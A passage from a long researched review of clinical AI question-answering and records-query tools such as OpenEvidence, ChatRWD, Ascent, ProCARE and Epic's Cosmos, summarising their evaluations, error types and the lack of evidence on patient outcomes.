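The Stanford consultation service handled about 150 consultations in roughly two years. OpenEvidence supported over 20 million in January 2026 alone, according to a joint announcement by the company and Sutter Health (2026), a hospital group in northern California. Truveta's *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool* (2026) gives the company's figure for April as nearly 27 million.

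The most detailed account of this use is a study that *JAMA* published on 15 October 2026. It covers 271 million questions from more than 950,000 American clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a summary for Swiss doctors, monthly users rose from 355 to over 703,000, and 90% of them return from one month to the next. Feng and colleagues counted more than seven million questions in one week of June, or about ten per active user.

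Questions about treatment made up 33.1% of the total and questions about diagnosis 13.9%. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, where doctors have the hardest time spotting a wrong answer. The study did not measure the answers' accuracy or their effect on patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and *JAMA*'s publisher licenses content to the company.

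### Into the patient's record

At first, doctors had to open OpenEvidence separately and describe the patient themselves. In February 2026 Sutter announced that its doctors would be able to search OpenEvidence from inside Epic, their electronic record system. Mount Sinai in New York has also added it to its records system.

Cedars-Sinai (2026), a Los Angeles hospital group, went further in May with a version that links the search to the patient's own procedures, illnesses, drugs and allergies. The hospital group plans to add its own treatment protocols. It says that OpenEvidence will not store the patient's information, and that a committee reviews every AI tool before use and audits its effects afterwards.

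On 3 December OpenEvidence offered every American hospital free integration with the hospital's record system, Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*. The offer covers any record system, with no licence or integration fees, according to Pennic (2026) in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*.

A link to the patient's record should help with the first failure in the statin example, because the system would receive the woman's age, diagnosis and prescriptions even if the doctor typed none of them. But the link also brings in a lot of irrelevant detail, which a study of harmful advice found can make answers worse.

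### EvidenceGrade

On 10 July, OpenEvidence (2026) announced EvidenceGrade, a feature that shows doctors how strong the cited evidence is. It uses an automated version of GRADE, the rating method used in Cochrane reviews and World Health Organization guidelines. In *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, Pennic (2026) explains that the feature is meant to address language models' tendency to give a small observational study the same weight as a blinded randomised trial.

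GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the grade if the studies are biased, imprecise or inconsistent, if journals probably left negative results unpublished, or if the patients differ from those in the question. They can raise it if the effect is very large. In the statin example, evidence from ten observational studies would probably be rated low. Evidence from a good trial in people in their sixties would start at high, but reviewers would lower it by a level or more for an 84-year-old with memory trouble.

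That last step takes judgement, and the grade a language model gives may be a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested 22 openly available models on medical claims with known grades. A claim's strength could be read from a model's internal activity, but not from the grade the model gave when asked. The largest model had 70 billion parameters. The study did not test EvidenceGrade, which may not work by asking a model for a grade.

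Even if EvidenceGrade graded perfectly, it could grade only the studies the search found. If the search missed the one good trial, EvidenceGrade would correctly label the rest "low", and the doctor might conclude that no better evidence existed.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

Doctors can also ask a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, which may search the web but has no special medical library. Two studies in June 2026 compared the two kinds of tool and reached opposite conclusions.

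Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published the first in *Nature Medicine*. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a similar product, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the general-purpose models did better on all three tests. Two of the tests used 500 questions from public benchmarks, and three AI models judged the answers. The third used 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. Three physicians from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had written it.

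OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It said the general-purpose models had probably seen the benchmark questions in training, a problem the journal's reviewers had also raised. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the NYU team had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and been refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed the relevant interests. UpToDate complained that nobody could reproduce the study because the researchers had released only a sample of the 100 questions.

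The objection about training data is valid for the two public benchmarks, but it doesn't apply to the 100 questions from doctors. Two outside experts told Spichak that those questions were the most compelling part of the study.

Feng and colleagues ran the second comparison. They took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence and collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with web search switched on for the last three. The 149 physicians who judged the answers saw two at a time, in their own specialty and without the systems' names. The *win difference* is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost:

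| Win difference, in points | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

These results are physicians' preferences, and many comparisons ended in a tie. On accuracy, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in the other 40%. They had no answer key, and the median time for a comparison was 127 seconds, too short to check much. Physicians who judged the same pair agreed only modestly. The scores in the table come from physicians who saw the text without its citations, so they could judge "quality of sources" only by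 what the text mentioned.

Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and its deficit on accuracy disappeared when its answer was longer.

OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. The researchers have no affiliation with the company. They fixed the analysis plan in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings. The result also held among physicians without an OpenEvidence account (+22.6 on accuracy) and, more weakly, on questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark (+14.1). The preference looks real, but the response rate is too low to tell how common it is.

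The results most likely differ because the questions came from different sources. Feng and colleagues point out that NYU's real queries came from its hospital version of ChatGPT, while theirs came from OpenEvidence. Doctors probably take different problems to each. Adam Rodman, a Boston physician who studies these tools, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Each study may have used the kind of question that suited the tool that performed best in it.

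NYU's use of AI judges probably explains less. When Feng and colleagues had the three general-purpose models judge the same answers, the models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, though they ranked the lower-placed systems differently and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

### How often the advice could cause severe harm

The physicians in the NYU study rated answers for safety as well as correctness, clarity and completeness. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test focused on harm, which the team extended to newer models in 2026. The test has 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. For each case, Wu and colleagues listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, for a total of 4,249 across all cases. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (certain to do more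 harm than good) to 9 (essential).

A system writes a plan for each case, and a language model checks the plan against the ratings. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

One case concerned a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the infusion more slowly, with drugs to prevent a reaction.

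The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical RAG tools. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, but Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between the four, so the result favours this type of tool rather than any one product. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. They are hard to notice because an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one. But the scoring was strict and often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Some of the omitted steps are ones any doctor would take without being told. The error rates are useful for comparing systems, but they are not estimates of how many patients come to harm.

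Two further results matter for tools inside hospital records. Every system did worse when Wu and colleagues changed irrelevant details of the cases, such as an unrelated earlier illness. The clinical tools declined less than the general-purpose models, but a real chart contains far more irrelevant detail than these cases did. When the team typed cases into the products by hand, as a doctor would, the scores were lower than in automated testing of the same products, though updates between the two rounds may explain part of the gap.

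### A trial with doctors but no patients

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. An automatic grader then scored the plans against the specialists' ratings.

Physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but lower than the leading models did alone. Some never opened the tool. Those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case with it and often left out its good suggestions. If they had adopted all of GPT-5.4's suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's own. The physicians relied on the tool too little, but GPT-5.4's advice was mostly sound, and the study didn't test how they would have handled bad advice.

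In July, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians in an independent Stanford-Harvard study, apparently this one, had chosen it more often than all other AI chatbots combined. That shows popularity, but Wu and colleagues found that only some of the tools physicians chose were associated with better plans. Because the physicians picked their own tools, even those associations don't show that the tools improved the plans.

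The study included no patients, and Spichak found a lack of data linking any of these products to patients' health. Rodman doesn't think anyone expects a reference work to affect outcomes. That is a fair defence of a textbook, but a weaker one of a product that combines the literature with a patient's own record. When Cedars-Sinai adopted such a product from OpenEvidence, the company's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said it would "drive better outcomes".

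### Smaller tests and newer models

Other evaluations are harder to interpret. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of research up to January 2026, found eleven studies and called the evidence heterogeneous. In an unpublished study from December 2025, reported by Boing Boing, OpenEvidence answered fewer than 45 of 100 harder medical questions correctly, although it had scored 100% on the US medical licensing exam.

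*OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers gave OpenEvidence 60 written cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. Its mistakes tended towards too much caution, whereas ChatGPT Health, a product for the public, had underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies in the same cases. Too much caution is the better error for a single patient, but Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who likes OpenEvidence, told Spichak it would be "a huge waste of resources" to follow every recommendation.

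All of these products have changed since they were tested. Feng and colleagues tested the version of OpenEvidence available on 15 June 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than the ones in the two June comparisons. In September OpenEvidence introduced three new models for clinicians, and another, Darwin, scored 100% on MedQA, a benchmark of exam questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). The exam score is weak evidence of better advice, because all ten systems in the evidence-traceable benchmark scored near the maximum on knowledge of guidelines but averaged 0.236 on evidence-based decisions.

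### A question nobody has studied

Suppose OpenEvidence had existed in 2010, and Frankovich had asked it whether to give the girl with lupus an anticoagulant. She had already looked for a study of such a patient and found none. According to EMARKETER, the company claims the system won't answer when there is no concrete evidence. A refusal would have been correct, but Frankovich would still have had no published evidence to guide her decision.

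An answer built from near matches would be more dangerous. A similarity search returns the highest-ranked passages, however poorly they match, unless its designers set a minimum score. Her question might have returned studies of adults with lupus or of children with other kidney diseases. An answer that cited these real studies without a warning that their patients were different would have sounded just as sure as one based on trials in children like the patient.

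Access to the girl's record would have made the question more precise but added no evidence, because the system would have read only her chart, not those of the 98 earlier patients. Frankovich needed to know how many of those children had developed clots, and a search could not have found that number before she counted them herself.

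## ChatRWD and later agents that run a new study on request

A program that queries patient records might have counted clots for Frankovich, which a literature search could not have done. ChatRWD, from Atropos Health, runs a new study within minutes of a doctor typing a question. At Stanford's consultation service, a doctor interviewed whoever asked the question. ChatRWD uses a language model to interpret it instead, and the doctor who typed it may be the only person who looks at the study before it runs.

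### From a typed question to a result

Low and colleagues asked ChatRWD, among other things, whether drugs made for migraine prevent more emergency visits over a year than general painkillers do. The software answers such a question in five steps:

1. A language model rewrites the question as a PICO. Here the population is people with migraine, the intervention is migraine drugs, the comparator is general painkillers and the outcome is emergency visits. The model also decides what type of study the question needs.
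2. The software searches a library of ready-made phenotypes for those closest in meaning to each part of the PICO.
3. Fixed rules combine the phenotypes into a query, written in the language of ACE, the search engine that the Stanford team had built.
4. A separate program selects the cohorts and runs the statistics.
5. The language model summarises the results.

The doctor can correct the PICO and the phenotypes on a web page before the study runs.

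An ordinary program calculates the number of patients and the relative risk, so the model has less chance to invent them. A study like this can still fail if the query selects the wrong patients, because the program will calculate correct statistics for whatever group it is given. It can also fail if the analysis mishandles the right patients' data or the summary overstates a correct result.

### Fifty questions and nine physicians

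Low and colleagues tested ChatRWD in a 2024 preprint, later published in *Digital Health* as *Answering real-world clinical questions* (2025). They put 50 questions to ChatRWD, OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models of the time (ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Nine physicians rated every answer. An answer counted as relevant and evidence-based if at least five of them said it addressed the exact question and rested on reasonable evidence, and as actionable if at least five said it was good enough to justify or change their practice.

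Three reviewers had searched the literature for each of the 50 questions. They classed 23 as novel, meaning they found no obvious match for the combination of disease, treatments and outcome.

| Share of questions | OpenEvidence | ChatRWD |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and evidence-based, all 50 | 24% | 58% |
| – 23 novel questions | 8.7% | 65.2% |
| – 27 questions with existing literature | 37.0% | 51.9% |
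| Actionable, all 50 | 30% | 44% |
| – 23 novel questions | 8.7% | 52.2% |
| – 27 questions with existing literature | 48.2% | 37.0% |

Most of ChatRWD's lead comes from the novel questions. Where literature existed, the physicians found OpenEvidence's answers actionable more often, on 13 questions versus 10 for ChatRWD. The gap is only three questions, and the printed list includes one of the 27 questions twice. The preference still makes sense because, as one rater explained, OpenEvidence's sources had gone through peer review and generally had stronger designs, such as randomised trials.

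The general-purpose models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to only 2–10% of the questions. They had to cite studies from memory, and more than 40% of the citations from Claude and Gemini matched nothing in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. These results are now out of date. The general-purpose models in the June 2026 comparisons with OpenEvidence were far newer, and they did better than OpenEvidence in one of the two.

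Agents that search the literature have also improved. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four openly available agents on 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. When the agents could find the review, their average scores ranged from 0.839 to 0.895. They failed on 2.3% of answers when they had read the review and 29.8% when they had never retrieved it. So a good search agent now does well on questions that somebody has already answered, and ChatRWD's main use is still for questions that nobody has studied, as Low and colleagues suggested.

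### How far to trust the 58%

The test favoured ChatRWD in several ways. Atropos Health staff chose the questions, ran them through the systems, designed the rating scheme and trained the raters. The nine physicians did not work for the company and declared no competing interests, but they are co-authors of the paper.

The questions also had to suit ChatRWD. Each compared two active treatments, using phenotypes already in its library, and none concerned a dose, a route, the length of treatment or a choice between treating and not treating. But more than half of the requests that Stanford's service completed were for a count, a rate or some other description, so the 58% doesn't show how often ChatRWD could answer the questions that doctors bring. Some of the 50 questions also seem unlikely to come up at the bedside. One is whether the length of hospital stay for gallbladder removal differs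 between people taking a statin and people taking niacin, which nobody had studied, perhaps because nobody had needed to.

The raters knew which system had written each answer because the formats are easy to recognise. They also disagreed a good deal, so nine other physicians might have produced noticeably different percentages. On scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the nine scored 0.46 when sorting ChatRWD's answers into categories of quality and 0.24 when judging whether those answers were actionable.

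### Why "actionable" does not mean true

Low and colleagues did not compare any of ChatRWD's answers with the result of a randomised trial. Two specialists in medical data checked the phenotypes and the query code, and the physicians judged the finished reports. A physician can tell from a report whether it addresses the right question, whether the design is sensible and whether the groups are large enough, but cannot tell what the records left out.

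The kidney-stone comparison would have done well in such a review because it involved two established operations and a clear definition of success. A urologist could reasonably have called its overall result actionable, even though that result was misleading.

One of the nine raters wasn't sure that a ChatRWD study alone would ever change their practice, "especially for important questions" such as which chemotherapy to prescribe, and had answered as if the form asked whether they would *consider* a change. The same rater saw some ChatRWD studies that looked strong but contradicted published research that otherwise looked high-quality. When studies conflict like this, probably at least one is wrong or they covered different patients, and the test provided no way to tell which. Another rater wanted ChatRWD to adjust better for confounders.

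The physicians found 44% of the answers actionable, which measures how convincing the reports were. That matters because doctors won't use a report that doesn't convince them, but the figure doesn't show how often a doctor who acted on a report would have chosen the better treatment.

### Queries that find the wrong patients

Of ChatRWD's 47 answers, 21 (44.7%) had a mis-specified study, and nine (19.1%) had a major fault. The cause was almost always a bad phenotype. For example, the list of migraine drugs in the migraine question included antibiotics, and the leg-surgery phenotype included arm operations. Occasionally the software got the logic wrong instead, reading "and" as "or" in a combination of drugs. One rater noticed that ChatRWD typically ignored time limits, such as "in the last year".

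A few wrong codes can reverse a result. In an invented example for the migraine question, people on migraine drugs average 0.3 emergency visits a year and people on general painkillers average 0.4, so the migraine drugs look better. People with migraine who took an antibiotic average 0.6, because infections also send people to hospital. If wrong codes add enough of these antibiotic users to make up half of the "migraine drug" group, the group's average rises to 0.45 and the painkillers look better, even though the statistics program made no mistake.

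The physicians didn't always mark down answers based on mis-specified studies. They rated 29 answers relevant and evidence-based, but only 26 of the 47 were free of mis-specification, so at least three of those 29 had a study that reviewers considered mis-specified. The faults may have been minor, or some raters may have overlooked them, since a list of codes is more tedious to read than the chart beside it.

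A doctor who read the drug list before the study ran could have deleted the antibiotics. Low and colleagues don't say whether anyone made such corrections during the test. If nobody did, a user who makes them might get better results than theirs.

The risk of a wrong cohort grows with the complexity of the database. ChatRWD had one database, prepared in advance, and a curated library. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the basic part of the Mayo Clinic's records alone has more than 150 tables and 2,000 documented fields. A drug can appear in one place when a doctor orders it and in another when the patient receives it, and a query that uses the wrong one still returns patients.

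The Mayo team built artificial databases with such ambiguities, the largest with 1,024 tables, and gave three systems the same 24 study protocols, twice each. An adapted version of an earlier system, HealthFlow, wrote programs that ran in 41 of its 48 attempts, but only one produced a fully correct cohort. In 23 of those 41 attempts, it returned an empty cohort when the correct one contained patients. The Mayo team's own system was right in 44 of 48 attempts. The team adapted the competing systems itself, so they may not have performed at their best, but that alone can't explain why so few of the programs that ran were correct.

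Most of the Mayo system's advantage came from giving the model the hospital's written procedures at the step where each one applied. In the three harder databases, the system built complete and correct cohorts in 95.1% of attempts, compared with 60.4% when the model had to search for the procedures itself and zero when it had none. The system had more difficulty with 13 real requests from Mayo doctors. It picked 60.7% of the tables the hospital's analysts had used, though some of the differences may reflect changes the doctors made while the analysts were working.

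In each test, the team clarified one requirement and let the system revise its work. Across all four databases, the revisions corrected 19 faulty cohorts but made 11 correct ones faulty. A doctor who changes one definition in a tool of this kind therefore has reason to recheck the others before trusting the new result.

### A kidney test copied from the instructions

Models can make query errors even when they need only one patient's data. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, to a copy of the patient records at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, updated every 24 hours. Programmers had written the queries in advance, so the model only had to choose one and fill in the patient and dates. The team set it six tasks on the records of eight patients with a bloodstream infection, and ran each task ten times.

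The model always chose the right kind of query. It was nearly perfect on simple tasks, such as finding the latest body weight. The hardest task was counting the days a patient received the antibiotic vancomycin after blood cultures turned negative, and for some patients the model was wrong all ten times.

The most worrying error concerned one man's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function that doctors use to set drug doses. In one run, the model searched a single day's results, found no creatinine, extended the search to the day before and returned the correct answer, 113.6. In another run, it stopped after the first search and returned 21.5, a number from an example in its instructions of how to format the reply. A clearance of 21.5 would mean severe kidney disease, and a doctor who believed it might have given the man too little vancomycin for a dangerous infection.

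Other failures were obvious. When asked for a white blood cell count, the model once requested nearly four months of results, which came to 2,513 records when the limit was 1,000. It replied with an error message instead of a count.

A case with eight patients and a model from early 2025 can't show how often current systems make such errors. But it does show why it is sensible for ChatRWD to use a separate statistics program, which prevents the model from making up a result. It also shows the limit of that design, because the model still interprets the question, and that interpretation determines what the program counts.

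### Ascent and the questions with traps

A query can select the right patients but still measure the wrong thing about them. Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, describe a system that the drug company Bayer uses to analyse patient records and a set of questions designed to provoke this kind of mistake.

Ascent gives a language model 31 tools. The model can look at how a database is organised, translate a diagnosis into codes and see how many patients have each code. It can also build a cohort, show how many people each criterion removes, and compare an answer with published research. If a question is vague, the system can show the user the interpretations that would change the answer. ChatRWD follows a fixed order of steps, whereas Ascent's model chooses what to do next and, if a search returns no patients, can look for the reason and try again.

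The test set, called EPITRAP, has 156 questions for one American database of health records and 153 for the same data in OMOP, a standard layout that many hospitals use. Each question is easy to get wrong in one known way. For example, one is what share of adults develop gout within a year. The obvious query counts everyone with a gout code in that year, including people who have had gout for a decade. Suppose 400 of 10,000 adults have a gout code this year, and 350 of them already had gout when the year began. The obvious query gives 4%. The correct query leaves out those 350 people and counts 50 new cases among the remaining 9,650, or about 0.5%.

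Another question requires finding patients with blood glucose above 250 mg/dL. Some laboratories report glucose in mmol/L, where the same level is about 14, so a query that compares the raw numbers with 250 misses all of their patients. Other traps reverse cause and effect. For example, when people take a painkiller for the early symptoms of an undiagnosed disease, the painkiller can later appear to have caused the disease.

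Ziletti and colleagues compared agents with a fixed pipeline, which wrote a query, looked up the codes, ran the query once and reported the result. They also varied the model and the software that ran it:

| Share of traps avoided | Original database | OMOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 50% | 49% |
| Agents using Claude Sonnet 5 | 75–83% | 62–84% |
| Agents using DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72–75% | 57–75% |
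| Agents using gpt-oss-120b | 38–54% | 47–61% |

Being able to look at results and revise them helped the two stronger models a great deal but did little for the weakest. Telling a model to criticise its own work was less useful. It raised Sonnet 5's score by 7 or 8 points in one setup but brought no consistent gain in the others, and it increased tool calls by 27% on average. A model's statement that it has double-checked an answer therefore gives a doctor little reason to trust that answer more.

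The questions are designed to provoke mistakes, so these figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use. Ziletti and colleagues put accuracy on routine descriptive questions at over 95%. But each question tests for only one mistake, so an answer can pass and still be wrong for another reason. Two language models graded each answer. They disagreed on 18% of the original set and 13% of the OMOP set, and a third model settled those cases. Anthropic made the third model and one of the first two, as well as Sonnet 5, so the grading could have favored Sonnet, though DeepSeek's scores were close to Sonnet's in several setups.

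Such errors also occurred outside testing, when Bayer used Ascent. Between 12 July and 21 September 2026, 36 people made 13,002 calls to its tools. Some queries counted billing records instead of hospital stays. Some automatic code lists went beyond the intended condition, and others left out codes that the database used. Statistics from mostly empty columns could describe a small part of the cohort as if it were the whole. Ziletti and colleagues write that the mistakes that mattered caused no error messages and produced plausible numbers. Users often found them by noticing something odd, such as a count of zero or an almost perfect match.

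Ascent doesn't estimate the effects of treatments, so its test leaves out confounding, the main danger in the comparisons that ChatRWD makes.

### Summaries that go beyond the result

The summary can overstate the result even when the query and analysis are correct. For example, a table might show that patients on one drug had fewer heart attacks, while the summary states that the drug prevents them. One of Low and colleagues' raters called ChatRWD's summaries reliable, but the test did not separately measure overstatement.

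In Gumus's test of agents that search the literature, the agents' most common fault was expressing the wrong degree of certainty, which they did in 19–33% of runs. The wording was too strong in 78% of those cases. This suggests that roughly one answer in five sounded more certain than the evidence allowed, even though the evidence came from careful reviews that stated how certain it was.

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProCARE*, try to prevent this by making every factual sentence in a report prove where it came from. Their system works in stages:

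1. Software profiles the database. It lists each column, how often the column is blank, and what it can stand for, such as the date of surgery or an outcome.
2. A language model turns the request into a formal plan, with the patients, dates, variables, method and kinds of claim that the report may make.
3. A program compares the plan with the profile. It rejects a plan that uses a missing column or puts dates in an impossible order.
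4. The model writes and runs the analysis. If a check fails, the model learns which rule it broke and repairs that part.
5. The model writes the report, and each factual claim needs an *evidence certificate*.

A certificate links a claim to the result file that supports it, the code that produced the file, the part of the plan that called for the analysis, and the columns used. It also records any assumptions. A program then checks whether these agree, for instance on the number of patients and the time period, and whether the plan allows wording as strong as the claim's. If a claim fails, the system deletes it or rewrites it as a limitation.

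The liver-cancer data that Fan and colleagues used show why this is necessary. The data cover 1,295 patients at one hospital, with 12,847 visits recorded on 54 linked sheets. One column for the date the cancer returned is blank in 91.5% of entries. A blank may only mean that nobody wrote down a date, so it would be careless to conclude that the cancer rarely came back. The sheets for details of side effects contain no valid records. It would be true to report that "no severe side effects were recorded", but a reader would take this to mean that the treatment was safe. The correct response is that questions about side effects can't be answered in detail from these data.

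Fan and colleagues wrote 12 questions about these patients and phrased each with three levels of detail, which made 36 tasks. They ran ProCARE against other systems, including two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code:

| | Code ran | Claims traceable to evidence | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCARE | 92% | 90% | 6% |
| ProCARE without certificates | 92% | – | 26% |
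| Codex | 89% | 69% | 14% |
| Claude Code | 86% | 66% | 16% |

Most of the difference came from the certificates. Without them, ProCARE made more unsupported claims than the general agents did, mainly by asserting causes or comparisons that its analysis couldn't establish. With them, 6% of its claims were still unsupported. Its reports averaged 6.4 factual claims, so that is about two unsupported claims in every five reports. The rate was 3% when the request specified the method and 9% when it gave only the goal, as a doctor's typed question usually does.

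Fan and colleagues measured support partly by ProCARE's own rules, which they acknowledge may favour it. Five experts who didn't know where each output came from also rated the plans, code, charts and writing, and their ratings broadly followed the automatic scores. On three public datasets, ProCARE's code ran in only 58–64% of tasks, and 7–9% of its claims had no support.

A certificate shows that a sentence matches the analysis, but not that the analysis is right about the world. The sentence "Keyhole surgery was associated with a higher success rate, 82.6% against 78.0%" would probably be certified, because it would have a result file, working code and valid columns behind it. Fan and colleagues also say that a successful run doesn't establish that a study has controlled confounding or found a cause. Some readers may still trust a certified sentence more than an ordinary one, even though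 certification doesn't test whether the treatment works.

### Minutes to run, longer to check

Ascent's agents took between 3 and 11 minutes a question on average. People take much longer to check the result. Five analysts who had used the Mayo system estimated that a typical study takes a median of 40 hours of work without it and 28 hours with it, assuming a doctor replies to every query immediately. Investigators at Mayo review the cohort before the analysis starts, and specialists at Bayer judge whether a definition or method is defensible.

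A doctor using ChatRWD between appointments doesn't have the time, and usually doesn't have the training, to check a study for errors. The Stanford team argued in 2019 that this was the reason to keep an expert involved. ChatRWD lets the doctor edit the PICO and phenotypes, so the doctor can make some of the corrections an expert could, but it gives little help in finding what needs correcting. It would help if ChatRWD flagged any drug or operation that looks out of place in a list.

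Nobody has shown that these systems improve patients' health. The published tests of ChatRWD, Ascent, ProCARE and the Mayo system did not follow patients whose doctors had used the answers. Research on medical agents in general has the same gap. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, identified 557 studies and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small groups of experts.

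Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?*, built a benchmark from published observational studies, which agents have to carry out from the original protocols. This is a reasonable test of skill, but it rewards agents for reproducing a study's results even when confounding has biased them.

An automatic system is fast enough to be tested more thoroughly. At five minutes each, it could run all 137 pairs in Stanford's larger set of negative controls in less than 12 hours, and repeat this after every update. It could also be tested on comparisons that randomised trials have already settled, preferably trials too recent to be in the model's training data. Low and colleagues' 50 questions included no such controls, so a doctor reading a ChatRWD report doesn't know whether its false-positive rate is better or worse than the Stanford service's 20%.

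## Epic's Cosmos: similar patients and predicted futures inside the records system

To use ChatRWD, a doctor has to open it and type a question. Epic Systems makes the records software itself, so it can put figures about earlier patients on the screen where the doctor already works, much as the Green Button proposal described. Epic has 43.7% of the market for hospital records systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

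The figures come from Cosmos, Epic's pool of de-identified records. In August 2026 Judy Faulkner, Epic's chief executive, said it covered more than 320 million patients and 23 billion encounters, such as office visits and hospital stays. Epic has built several tools on Cosmos for use during care. Three of them use earlier patients' records to inform decisions about a new patient. Best Care Choices for My Patient shows how similar patients fared on each treatment. Look-Alikes finds doctors who have treated comparable cases. Curiosity simulates what may happen to a patient next, and Epic plans to add it to the records system in March 2027.

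### A pool that hospitals agreed to fill

When Shah was promoting the Green Button, he said that any hospital chief would throw out anyone who proposed sharing data. More than 330 organisations in four countries now share data through Cosmos (Howat, Martell and colleagues, *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation*, 2026). They pay no licence fees to take part, according to Epic's *Overview of Cosmos* (2023).

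When someone updates a patient's record, the hospital's software sends the change to Cosmos almost at once. A scrambled identifier lets Epic merge one person's records from several hospitals without using the person's name. The merged record includes care that a single hospital's data would miss, but not care at hospitals outside Cosmos. For 63% of patients, the data come from only one organisation. Although 117 million patients have five or more years of data, they are only 39% of the total, which limits what researchers can learn from Cosmos about long-term outcomes.

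The American patients in Cosmos resemble the census population in age, sex, race and insurance. That makes Cosmos a good source for estimating how common a disease is, but it doesn't remove confounding.

Doctors with access can query Cosmos without writing code, using a program called SlicerDicer. It calculates risk ratios and runs what Howat and colleagues list as "unmatched cohort studies". A urologist who used it to compare two kidney-stone operations would get the misleading overall rates unless Cosmos recorded stone size and the urologist thought to filter by it. Matching patients properly requires a trained user to write the analysis.

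Outsiders have little chance to check the results. Users must belong to a contributing organisation or an affiliate, such as its university. For another company to get access, Cosmos's elected governing council must recommend it, a majority of participants must vote for it and Epic must agree. *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI* calls access to such pools of records "vendor controlled". Still, many contributors are universities with their own statisticians, and researchers have published more than 140 peer-reviewed papers using the data.

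### What Best Care Choices leaves unexplained

Epic's *'Best Care' Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022) describes a planned pilot starting with high blood pressure. By August 2026, Best Care was live at nearly 60 organisations.

In TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026), Faulkner said the display shows doctors how common the patient's diagnosis is among similar patients, and whether another diagnosis is more common with the same symptoms. Doctors can also see which treatments those patients had and how they did.

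The website Epic's *Cosmos* promises "insights into how similar patients responded" to treatments, and the 2023 overview promises to show "what's worked best for similar patients". TechTarget explains that the patients are "medically and demographically similar". None of these descriptions includes:

- the features that make two patients similar, or how closely they have to match
- any adjustment for differences between the people who had each treatment
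- the uncertainty the doctor sees, such as a confidence interval or the number of patients behind each percentage

Epic may tell its customers more than it tells the public. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health IT news and digital transformation trends* reports that the company will keep giving them documentation on its AI tools, even though a federal rule has dropped some disclosure requirements. But doctors and patients who rely on the public descriptions can't tell whether "worked best" means more than "had the best average". Ng and colleagues, by contrast, published the rules of IBM's comparable tool, so readers can see that its timing favoured a change of treatment.

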